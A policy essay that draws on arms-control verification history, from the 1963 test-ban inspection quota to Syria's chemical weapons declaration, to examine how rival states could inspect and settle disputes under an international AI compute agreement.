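The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Each could detect explosions in the air from far away, but underground tests produced tremors that seismologists could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered three visits a year, according to Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, but the Americans wanted 20.

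The American negotiator Arthur Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, describes the formula for the number of inspections as one for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists counted about 60 such tremors a year on their territory, which would mean 12 inspections, while American scientists thought there might be 100, which would mean 20. As instruments improved, Dean lowered his figure to between eight and ten. By February 1963 the American figure was seven, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that a lower estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes had made the reduction possible (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963).

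Seismology does not fully explain the figure of seven inspections, though. At a White House meeting that month, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted a figure of about 60 suspicious events a year, for which the old formula would have required 12 inspections. He thought six, or eight to ten, would be enough to prevent a significant test, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). The director of the CIA disagreed, arguing that the Soviet Union could plan a useful series of tests without much danger of detection. President Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections or even five, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

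A simple calculation shows how much doubt each number would have left, assuming that 60 tremors a year look suspicious and that inspectors choose among them at random and recognise any test site they visit.

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching one secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 20 | 33% | 88% |

Real inspectors would have done better because they would have picked the most suspicious tremors, such as one in a region without earthquakes. But governments could not use seismology to decide whether 47% was enough or 23% too little. Daley argues that the Soviet figure of three and the American figure of seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

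Moscow objected to a higher number of inspections on the grounds that inspectors could spy. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1962, the American ambassador in Moscow had cabled his suspicion that Khrushchev wanted to conceal his relative weakness (State Department's *Editorial Note*). In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place.

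The same letter had to clear up a misunderstanding about the number of inspections. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of inspections in 1961, and Khrushchev renewed it in December 1962 because he believed Dean had proposed two to four a year. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev thought he had made a serious concession, then learned that the Americans wanted more. Kennedy had hoped Moscow would match the American reduction. Even a compromise at five might not have been enough, because Rusk made the American offer of seven conditional on agreement about how to choose the tremors, who would inspect them, and how large an area they could search and for how long.

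In July 1963 Khrushchev refused to allow any inspections, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could rely on its own instruments. They signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors, and these became routine.

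### Fifteen years of counting soldiers

In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, began talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) in Central Europe. NATO wanted each alliance to cut its ground troops there to about 700,000, and estimated that the Pact had 925,000. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) recounts that the Pact gave no figure until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. That December NATO presented an updated estimate that exceeded the Pact's figure by more than 150,000. To reach 700,000, the Pact would have to withdraw over 260,000 soldiers by NATO's count but only 105,000 by its own.

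Brady thinks the two alliances may have been using different counting rules, with NATO counting everyone in an army uniform and the Pact counting everyone who did a job that normally belonged to the ground forces. To find out, NATO asked for figures for each division. Pact officials replied that NATO was using the dispute to learn how their forces were organised, and NATO could not promise that the extra detail would explain the gap. The two sides exchanged more detailed figures in 1978, which showed that the gap was largest for Soviet and Polish troops. But when they updated their totals in 1980, they were still about 150,000 apart.

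The talks stalled even though both sides had accepted the same goal. In June 1978 the Pact agreed to the ceiling of 700,000, on condition that NATO accept its figures. NATO refused because the starting count determined how many troops each side would have to remove. The Pact said the two alliances were already about equal and that NATO was using the data to delay. The Pact also had its own reasons to resist larger cuts. The historian Christoph Bluth, who used Warsaw Pact archives, writes that it sought to preserve its advantages while constraining West Germany's forces.

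MBFR ended in early 1989 without an agreement. For the talks on conventional forces that opened in Vienna that March, NATO put less emphasis on an agreed starting count and more on limits and ways to verify them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze likewise said that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics". If each alliance may keep 20,000 tanks, inspectors mainly need to establish that it has no more than that, and they can do so without knowing whether it started with 50,000 or 60,000.

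The negotiators still needed a counting rule. NATO planned to propose a ceiling at 95% of its own current level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*. NATO said it had 16,424 tanks, which would set the ceiling at about 15,600. The Pact counted light tanks as well and said NATO had 30,690, which would set the ceiling at about 29,200. Starting counts also still mattered, as the later dispute over the Soviet naval units showed.

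The new approach probably helped, but Moscow had also changed. It had announced that it would cut its army by 500,000 troops, and in January 1989 the Pact publicly reported having 59,470 tanks, about 8,000 more than NATO had estimated. This openness made the Pact much easier to negotiate with.

### Why rivals cannot agree on proof

The political scientist James Fearon offered one explanation of why rivals fail to settle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and might get better terms by misrepresenting them. Neither can simply believe what the other says, so they may fail to reach such a settlement.

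Fearon's argument is about war, but it can be extended by inference to inspections, where it fits part of the test-ban story. Kennedy asked for seven inspections while privately considering five. Jacobson and Stein think both sides probably overstated their opening positions on the wider control system because they expected to bargain. When Moscow ended private talks in January 1963, American officials guessed that it still wanted a treaty and was holding out for better terms (State Department's *Editorial Note*). Six months later, Khrushchev refused all inspections.

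The main difficulty for this explanation is that rivals should learn about each other as they negotiate. The alliances in Vienna exchanged figures for years, yet the gap hardly changed. Fearon's article gives another reason why bargaining fails. A state may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep a deal once its power has grown, and better information about its present forces would not solve that.

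Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a state will accept limits only if it can see enough to be confident that its rival is complying, but that this access may expose weaknesses in the rival that would matter in a later crisis or war. If the inspecting state needs more access than the inspected state can safely give, they cannot make a deal, even if both would be better off with the limits. As Daley summarises their argument, the problem is worst when states cannot monitor from outside and the same buildings contain both permitted and forbidden work. An AI data centre fits that description, although outsiders can at least see a large one.

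Khrushchev's memoirs support this theory, but a government can also use a fear of spying as an excuse. He was willing to accept two or three inspections in December 1962 and none the following July. The American records contain no evidence that inspectors would have seen more in July, so secrecy alone does not explain the change. Secrecy is also not always the only reason verification talks fail. Daley notes that disputes over export controls and research on biological defences also contributed to the failure to create an inspection system for the biological weapons ban.

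In her history of nuclear verification, which Daley also draws on, Nancy Gallagher explains that scientists can measure the risk of missing a violation, but politicians and officials decide how much risk is acceptable, and so what counts as "adequate" verification. Opponents of an agreement can use a real uncertainty to set a standard no system will meet. In the test-ban debate, they pointed out that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the work would leave.

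American officials also disagreed about how much an undetected test would matter. Before the Moscow talks, Kennedy's advisers discussed a paper by the British physicist William Penney, who had concluded that secret underground tests could not change the strategic balance. Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, replied that this depended on what "strategic balance" meant, according to the *Office Diary* of Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission.

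Science also shaped the dispute, so Gallagher's argument would go too far if it treated every technical doubt as politics. Better seismology helped bring the American demand down from 20 inspections to seven. In 1959 the Americans introduced data suggesting that tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than experts had thought. Burr and Montford write that the data were wrong but complicated the negotiations. Evidence limited the range of numbers a government could reasonably defend, and politics had most influence within that range.

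### How many inspections deter cheating

A small game shows how the number of inspections depends on the stakes. Suppose a state gains 3 points if it cheats unnoticed, loses 7 if inspectors catch it, and gets 0 if it obeys. An inspection exposes cheating with probability 0.9. If inspectors visit with probability *p*, they catch a cheat with probability 0.9*p*, so a state that cheats can expect:

3 × (1 − 0.9*p*) − 7 × 0.9*p* = 3 − 9*p*

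The state has nothing to gain on average by cheating if it knows that inspectors will check at least one in three of its declarations (*p* ≥ 1/3). In general, with a gain of *b*, a loss of *c* and a detection probability of *d*, the inspection rate must be at least *b* / (*d*(*b* + *c*)).

The formula helps explain the disagreement of 1963. With seven inspections for 60 tremors and the same 90% detection rate, the chance of catching a single secret test would have been 10.5%. That would deter a government only if the harm from being caught was at least 8.5 times the value of the test. With three inspections, the harm would have to be at least 21 times the value. Two officials who agreed about the seismology could still choose different numbers of inspections because they disagreed about how much a test was worth or how much exposure would hurt.

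The loss also depends on what the accuser does with the evidence. Jacobson and Stein write that Western officials dreaded knowing about violations they could not prove. Their main penalty was to resume their own tests, and they thought they would need public proof to justify it. Intelligence they had to keep secret might convince them of a violation without deterring anyone.

Dean explained another difficulty with a small quota to his Soviet counterpart. If the Americans had only two or three inspections a year, they would always want to keep one in reserve, and after using one they would argue about whether to risk the next. Once they had used them all, the Soviet Union could test without fear of an inspection until the next year.

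False alarms make honesty less attractive. Suppose an inspection wrongly finds an honest state guilty 10% of the time and the state suffers the full penalty of 7. An honest state then expects to lose 0.7*p*, so the inspection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 33% to 36%. This small increase assumes that the penalty stays the same. Governments that know some findings are wrong may hesitate to punish anyone severely. If they halve the penalty, the required rate rises to 55%.

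They could instead require a second inspection to confirm the first. If the two inspections' errors are independent, the chance of wrongly condemning an honest state that inspectors visit falls from 10% to 1%, while the chance of exposing a cheat falls only from 90% to 81%. With the full penalty, inspectors would have to carry out first inspections on 37% of declarations. The extra visits would make the penalty easier to defend but give the inspected state more reason to worry about spying.

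### What changes for AI

An AI lead might be worth far more than a secret nuclear test. If the gain from cheating in the example rose from 3 to 30, inspectors would have to check 90% of declarations instead of a third. Above 63, even checking every declaration would not deter cheating, because inspectors would still miss one violation in ten. The penalty might also shrink, since a state with a decisive advantage could ignore sanctions. A dispute over the number of inspections could therefore stem from disagreement about how powerful AI will become.

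Daley thinks an agreement to monitor large training runs is most plausible when neither side expects a lead to last. A state that expected to gain a decisive lead would have little reason to warn its rivals. Daley proposes that states declare runs above a certain size and let others monitor them, which is more modest than a cap because states could continue developing AI. A state would have less reason to cheat because it could do the same work openly, though it would lose the advantage of surprise.

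Rusk's requirements for the test ban suggest another way to lower the stakes. He accepted that no verification system would be foolproof, but wanted any undetected violation to be too small to upset the military balance. He also wanted the United States to stay ready to resume testing if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. An AI agreement could meet the first requirement by setting a low enough limit on computing. The second would be harder to meet, because a state that kept its chips and staff ready for a large training run could appear to be preparing to cheat.

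Any agreed amount of doubt would also go out of date as the technology advanced quickly. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given model every year. After three years, a run of 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP could produce what took 10²⁴ when the parties signed. Inspectors who could reliably find only runs of the original size would miss it. Daley adds that models can gain abilities by using more computing while they answer questions, with no new training run. The parties would have to revise both the limit and the inspection rate regularly, and each revision would reopen the argument about how much proof is enough.

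Nuclear negotiators had more time than AI negotiators do. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants AI specialists to work in short cycles instead, starting with national or unofficial exercises if governments are not ready for joint ones.

Domestic opponents may be the hardest to satisfy, because they can always describe another way to cheat. Kennedy needed the Senate to approve a nuclear test ban treaty, but conservative Republicans there had demanded ironclad verification, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have blocked a treaty by testifying against it. An opponent of an AI limit could point to a hidden data centre or a training run split between several companies. To answer a critic such as David Sacks, negotiators would need to know which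 violations he wants detected and what chance of detecting each one he would accept.

Daley suggests testing such objections before they become demands for more access. Specialists would agree on the assumptions beforehand, disclose who funds them, let others repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty while keeping the methods of evasion secret. This would help separate serious loopholes from far-fetched ones, but only if both governments trusted the specialists.

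Kennedy also won support by offering things other than more proof. The Joint Chiefs accepted the limited treaty after attaching conditions on further nuclear testing and better national monitoring. Leaders seeking an AI agreement could make a similar bargain, for example by limiting only the largest data centres, which each country can watch for itself. That might get an agreement through a legislature, but developers could then move training to smaller sites, much as the nuclear powers moved tests underground.

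## Neutral verifiers and tie-breakers

Rivals who cannot agree on how much doubt to accept sometimes give part of the problem to a neutral body. That body can count, by applying an agreed rule and reporting the total, or inspect a site and collect evidence. It can also advise, by proposing an answer the parties are free to ignore, or decide, by giving a ruling they have promised to accept.

Governments are usually more willing to let an outsider collect evidence than judge what it means. The IAEA's inspectors took the samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration, but it was the governments on the agency's board that found North Korea in breach. In an AI dispute, both sides might trust a technician from a third country to count chips but not to judge whether a training run was legal.

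### Who inspects whom

In April 2026, about 60 specialists and students spent two days searching a database of arms control agreements, kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, for lessons about AI. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties made between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the parties' own inspectors, while in treaties with more members, 47% relied on an institution. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 31 agreements in the same data and divides that 47% into 26% for bodies that the treaty created and 21% for bodies that already existed.

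Under the INF Treaty, a typical two-party case, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If the United States and China made an AI agreement on their own, precedent would favour mutual inspection like this over a neutral agency. For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new agency, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to organise and an accused state would find it harder to dismiss an agency's findings as political. Institutions also use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

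Two-party treaties have tended to have stronger checks than multilateral ones. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, such as how much access inspectors get and whether a state can refuse them. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose. START scored 59 and New START 57, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, scored 19. The researchers attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", since each superpower wanted to inspect the other and could insist on it. These results don't show that a neutral agency would weaken a treaty between two rivals.

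Treaties give institutions a larger role when one state suspects another. Chennery and colleagues find that institutions are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge inspections in the database but only 21% of all the mechanisms. But the database records what treaties provide for, not what anyone has used. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that formal challenge inspections go unused when the suspected state has a great power as its patron.

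They give no examples, but Syria seems to fit. Russia protected its government for years, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention demanded a challenge inspection there. But members did not demand one anywhere else in the convention's first 25 years, so patronage cannot be the whole explanation. An accuser may also fear exposing its intelligence, provoking a demand in return, or finding nothing. A special decision in 2013 also let inspectors visit any site in Syria that a member named, which made a formal challenge less necessary.

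Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing data automatically trigger AI inspections, so that no government has to make the accusation. Negotiators would still have to choose the trigger, and a sensitive one would often send inspectors to compliant sites. But they could negotiate it before anyone knew which country it would put under suspicion.

### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and give them up to a new inspectorate, UNSCOM. Over the next seven years, the inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. They also accounted for all but two of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union.

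Iraq had secretly destroyed other weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors and with few records. When it admitted this, UNSCOM had to estimate how much Iraq had made and subtract an estimate of how much it had destroyed. This resembled the IAEA's accounting for plutonium, except that nobody had measured either quantity reliably. Iraq had denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons, so the inspectors had good reason to doubt its figures. It then said it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it. UNSCOM calculated from the materials Iraq had obtained that it could have made about three times that amount.

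The inspectors left in December 1998, just before an American and British bombing campaign. Their successors, UNMOVIC, arrived in November 2002 under Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA during its investigations in South Africa and North Korea. They soon faced a new discrepancy. Iraq had declared that it dropped 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document indicated that it had dropped 13,000. The other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

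Blix told the Security Council in February 2003 that this amount was unaccounted for, but added, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." American leaders had already made stronger claims. In January President Bush had told Congress that Iraq could have made 25,000 litres of anthrax and had given no evidence of destroying it. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the council that, by a conservative estimate, Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent.

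Iraq offered to have scientists measure how much anthrax it had poured into the ground. Blix replied that the results would be open to interpretation, and that inspectors would still need to know how much Iraq had produced. In less than four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found some empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpile. On 7 March Blix said that the remaining work would take months, not weeks or years. The United States and its allies invaded about two weeks later.

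The American-led Iraq Survey Group could then search the country without asking permission. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. American troops later found roughly 5,000 chemical munitions, all made before 1991 and many corroded. Some of the missing weapons therefore did exist, but not as a working arsenal. Iraqi scientists told investigators that they had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been too frightened to admit it.

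Nearly 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. The gaps in Iraq's accounts were only part of the case for invading. American officials also relied on false intelligence, including an informant's invented story about mobile biological laboratories, and the Bush administration wanted Saddam gone for wider reasons. But a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that intelligence analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof and looked for evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Inspectors could not have supplied that evidence for weapons Iraq had destroyed without witnesses.

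### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed more than 1,000 people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation destroyed, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. But inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, kept finding gaps in the declaration. By May 2026 they had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's 152nd monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They also had information about more than 100 locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared.

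President Bashar al-Assad's government obstructed the OPCW's inspectors. In 2021 it refused a visa to a team member who had visited repeatedly over seven years. The OPCW replied that Syria had no right to choose the inspectors, according to Al-Bab's *syria escalates non cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). That April the organisation's members had suspended Syria's voting rights for using poison gas, the first time they had punished a member this way, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

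Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. By May 2026 the inspectors had visited more than 20 of the suspected locations and thought at least four might belong in Syria's declaration. That month they also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In June Syria added a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used in making nerve agents, and empty munitions to its declaration, a UN official told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July and in August verified the destruction of 42 bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014.

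Those bombs were empty, so they do not show that Assad kept a large stock of weapons ready for use. Samples from buried barrels did contain chemical warfare agents, but the OPCW's report does not estimate how much Syria had hidden in total. Despite cooperation, 75 undeclared cylinders later disappeared from a site near Aleppo that the inspectors already knew about, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

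The search was still under way in late November 2026. Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's director-general, told member states on 24 November that there had been "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The newspaper's Arabic edition reported that earlier that month a team had identified equipment that Assad's government had probably used to make or deliver chemical weapons. Syria asked for a joint timetable for finishing the inspections and destruction and ending the special measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*.

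Russia, Assad's old ally, was unconvinced even by physical evidence. Britain told the Security Council that the discoveries in May were further proof of Assad's deception. Russia said that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that any new findings needed careful checking (*United Nations' ‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reported that in September Russia's ambassador accused the organisation of dragging out the process for more than a decade. Russia still joined the consensus to restore Syria's rights.

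Most of what was unaccounted for in Iraq had therefore been destroyed, while at least some of what was unaccounted for in Syria had been hidden. The inspectors could not have learned this from the discrepancies alone, because both governments had incomplete records, a history of lying, and obstructive officials. Independent checks strengthened the suspicion of hidden weapons in Syria and weakened it in Iraq. OPCW investigators found that Assad's air force had used sarin and chlorine on Syrians, including in 2017, years after the government had supposedly given up its weapons. In Iraq, inspectors went to sites that foreign intelligence agencies had suggested and found no stockpile.

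Treating a gap as proof of hidden weapons helped to start a war. But if the OPCW had closed Syria's file to end the argument, it would have left munitions and a nerve agent ingredient for anybody to find. Leaving the question open was more cautious, but it also had drawbacks, because Syria's declaration stayed in doubt for more than 12 years and Assad's forces continued to use chemical weapons during that time.

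### The eight-to-seven commission of 1877

In Iraq and Syria, neutral inspectors reported to governments that kept the power to decide. After the disputed presidential election of 1876, the US Congress instead set up a commission to decide the result.

Samuel Tilden, the Democrat, had 184 undisputed electoral votes, one short of a majority. Rutherford Hayes, the Republican, had 165 and needed all of the remaining 20 to win. Congress had received conflicting returns for those 20 votes, which came from Florida, Louisiana, South Carolina and one elector in Oregon. The Constitution did not specify who should choose between rival returns. Democrats controlled the House, and Republicans controlled the Senate.

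In January 1877 Congress created an Electoral Commission of five senators, five representatives and five Supreme Court justices. The parties split fourteen of the seats evenly. Four of the justices would choose the fifth, and almost everyone expected them to pick David Davis, an independent. The commission's rulings would stand unless both houses of Congress rejected them. Democrats supported the plan more strongly than Republicans, since Davis only had to side with Tilden once.

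Then the Illinois legislature, with Democratic votes, elected Davis to the US Senate, and he declined to serve on the commission. The remaining justices were all Republicans. The seat went to Joseph Bradley, and the commission awarded all 20 votes to Hayes by 8 to 7.

The commissioners disagreed mainly about the counting rule. Democrats wanted them to examine evidence that Republican officials in the South had thrown out valid votes. Republicans argued that the commission could consider only what the proper state officials had certified, and the majority agreed. In Oregon the Democratic governor had certified a Democratic elector, but the same majority relied instead on the state's official count, which favoured the Republican. A lawyer could defend both rulings, but the commissioners knew which candidate each would help. Even examining the ballots would not have settled who deserved to win,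 because white Democrats had used violence to keep Black Republicans from voting.

Democrats in the House delayed the final count while some of their Southern members talked to Hayes's allies. The count ended on 2 March with Hayes ahead 185 to 184. Within two months Hayes had ordered federal troops to stop guarding the statehouses in South Carolina and Louisiana, and the last Republican governments in the South collapsed.

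Historians disagree about how much of this came from a bargain. C. Vann Woodward argued in *Reunion and Reaction* (1951) that the two sides made a broad deal that included federal money for a Southern railway. Allan Peskin objected in 1973 that important parts of the supposed deal never happened. The railway did not get its money, and Southern Democrats did not help Republicans take control of the House. Even before the talks, Hayes had been inclined to change policy in the South.

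The commission decided who would be president. The bargain, to the extent there was one, helped finish the count and affected what the president would do next. Black Southerners, who lost the protection of federal troops, took no part in the negotiations.

Congress could have made its commission sturdier by naming Davis in the law, getting his consent, and agreeing on a neutral substitute. It could also have settled the rule on disputed certificates before the election. Rivals who create a tribunal for AI disputes could take these steps in advance. They should also avoid giving a single member the deciding vote, because each side would have a strong reason to influence who gets that seat.

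### Afghanistan's audit of 2014

The count in Afghanistan's 2014 presidential election was much more thorough. Abdullah Abdullah led Ashraf Ghani by 45% to 32% in the first round, but preliminary results of the June run-off gave Ghani 56.4%. Abdullah alleged massive fraud and threatened to reject the result. In July, US Secretary of State John Kerry persuaded both candidates to accept a UN-supervised audit of every ballot box, followed by a government of national unity.

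Foreign troops helped bring nearly 23,000 ballot boxes to Kabul. Auditors opened each box in front of observers and representatives of both campaigns, using a 16-point checklist that included broken seals and ballots with suspiciously similar marks. The campaigns had not agreed beforehand on what should invalidate a vote, so they argued about it during the audit. Abdullah's team walked out in late August. The UN then asked Ghani's team to leave as well, and the auditors finished without either.

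The audit found a great deal of fraud, but not enough to change the winner. The total fell by about 10%, from 7.95 million votes in the preliminary count to 7.12 million in the final one. Ghani's lead shrank from roughly 1,024,000 votes to 751,000, but he still had 55.3% of the vote.

The UN supervised and advised, but Afghanistan's own election commission kept the power to decide. Abdullah had accused the commission's chief electoral officer of organising fraud, and the officer had resigned in June. A neutral count was less valuable to Abdullah than it might have been because he did not trust the commission that would act on it.

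On 21 September the candidates signed a power-sharing agreement. Hours later the commission declared Ghani the winner but did not announce the vote totals, which Abdullah did not want published. The count made Ghani president, but the agreement required him to share power with Abdullah, who got the new post of chief executive, which the constitution did not mention.

Kerry's plan included a unity government before anyone had opened a ballot box, so the evidence from the boxes cannot have been the original reason for sharing power. The audit may still have helped by giving the candidates two months to negotiate and giving Abdullah a reason to accept second place. It did not make later counts more credible. After the 2019 election, the same two men each held an inauguration as president, and they needed another power-sharing deal in 2020.

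### The inspection rules in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft uses a neutral agency for counting, inspecting, advising and deciding. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It website, states would set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a technical staff and a 15-member council. A state could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, or the agency's own analysts could prompt one, but a majority of the council would have to approve it. The council would also decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

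The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) would have seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten. No member would have a veto, and an inspection would need eight of the fifteen votes. The United States, with British and French support, would need five elected members to approve an inspection of a Chinese data centre, while China, with Russian support, would need six to approve an inspection of an American one. A powerful patron could no longer block an inspection alone, but it could put pressure on the elected members.

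The voting rule could itself cause a dispute. One article requires approval by a majority of the council, or eight votes. Another requires only "a majority" and lets the council meet with two-thirds of its members present. If ten attended and six voted in favour, the accused state could argue that the vote had failed.

In the later version by Scher and colleagues, the council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it could act. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Both countries would probably find this version easier to sign, but it has no tie-breaker for a dispute between them.

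**Access within 24 hours.** Under the web version, the accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the agency's call for an inspection. In the meantime, others could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. This would make it hard to remove a rack of chips but would not stop anyone inside from deleting logs or sending a model's weights out over a cable. An accused state with a seat on the council might also learn of the request before the vote, giving it more than 24 hours' notice. The agency could reduce these risks by collecting hashes of the logs and tapping the cables in advance.

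**Inspectors approved by both sides.** Both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. This rule protects the accused from spies, but it would give every state the power over inspectors that the OPCW told Syria it did not have. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent some last-minute refusals. But the draft does not set a minimum length for a list, so a state could approve only three people and then claim that none were available. It also does not specify who would approve the inspectors on the accusing side if the agency's analysts, rather than a state, had prompted the inspection.

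Inspectors could carry out at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, though the council could change this limit by majority vote. If a country had 100 suspected sites, as Syria did, inspectors would need five years to visit each of them once. The limit would be less restrictive in practice because the agency would also have continuous access to declared data centres, so challenge inspections would mostly be for undeclared sites.

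The draft would also prevent some disputes like the one over Iraq's secretly destroyed weapons. States could not destroy AI chips without the agency's supervision, and a broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction. The rule does not cover model weights, so a state that deleted a forbidden model without witnesses could, like Iraq, be unable to prove that it had complied.

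The agency would rely partly on whistleblowers and on states' satellites and intelligence services to find undeclared sites. The draft forbids states to interfere with one another's national technical means or to conceal things from those means. All ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment in the Alva Myrdal database come from bilateral treaties, so including them in a multilateral treaty would be new.

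Giving all four jobs to one organisation could damage its credibility as an inspector. The OPCW began by checking whether Syria's declaration was complete, and in 2018 its members also asked it to identify who had carried out chemical attacks. Russia now disputes both kinds of work and accuses the organisation of acting politically. An AI agency might keep more of its credibility if a separate panel gave the verdicts. The draft, by contrast, gives the agency itself power over counting rules. Its director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change would last 30 days unless the council extended it. This would help the rules keep up with the technology, but a state suddenly put in violation by the change would probably not see the director-general as neutral.

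### Inspectors and instruments that both sides could trust

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers who work on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and paying that many people at the AI rate would cost $50 million to $300 million a year. At the draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100 chips, even $300 million would buy fewer than 10,000 chips. States limiting a technology this expensive could afford the salaries.

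Independent inspectors would be harder to find. Many qualified people have worked for the American or Chinese companies they would inspect, or own shares in them, and the auditors those companies pay have a similar conflict of interest. The agency could look for experts in third countries, but some of those countries depend on the United States or China for security or chips.

The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq show the risk of using inspectors who remain tied to their governments. UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from national governments, which continued to pay them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military, which Iraq had long alleged. UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, put its inspectors on UN contracts. That removed one conflict of interest, but inspectors could still report secretly to a former employer.

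Less specialised staff could do some of the agency's work. A technician can check the serial numbers of chips, and a rival can repeat the count. Only a few questions, such as whether code trains a model or only runs one, would need people who could earn a senior engineer's salary. Chennery and colleagues suggest that governments first oversee their own laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate. This would give more people relevant experience, although most would get it by working for one of the rivals.

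Rivals may doubt the neutrality of the agency's instruments as well as its staff. The draft mentions tamper-proof cameras, power sensors, monitoring devices on chips, and an agency facility that would rerun declared work. Either rival could suspect a hidden back door in equipment made by the other or the other's allies, even if it carried the agency's name.

Random checks could help reveal tampering. Suppose one state supplies 20 identical monitors and its rival picks ten at random to take apart. If the supplier had tampered with four of the 20, the rival would have about a 96% chance of opening at least one of those four. But the rival would also have to recognise the tampering, and the nuclear precedents that Cankaya describes suggest that this is realistic only for very simple chips.

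Cankaya's design for recomputation avoids part of this problem because each state would use its own computers, so neither would have to trust the agency's chips. The agency's staff could guard the isolated room, compare the outputs and keep the records. But if the outputs differed, the states would still need someone to decide why.

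## Disputes between AI companies, auditors and regulators

When an AI company and its government disagree, a court can usually decide who is right. Regulators can demand the company's records, and judges can enforce the demand. But competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to, so a pact to slow down and check on each other could be illegal.

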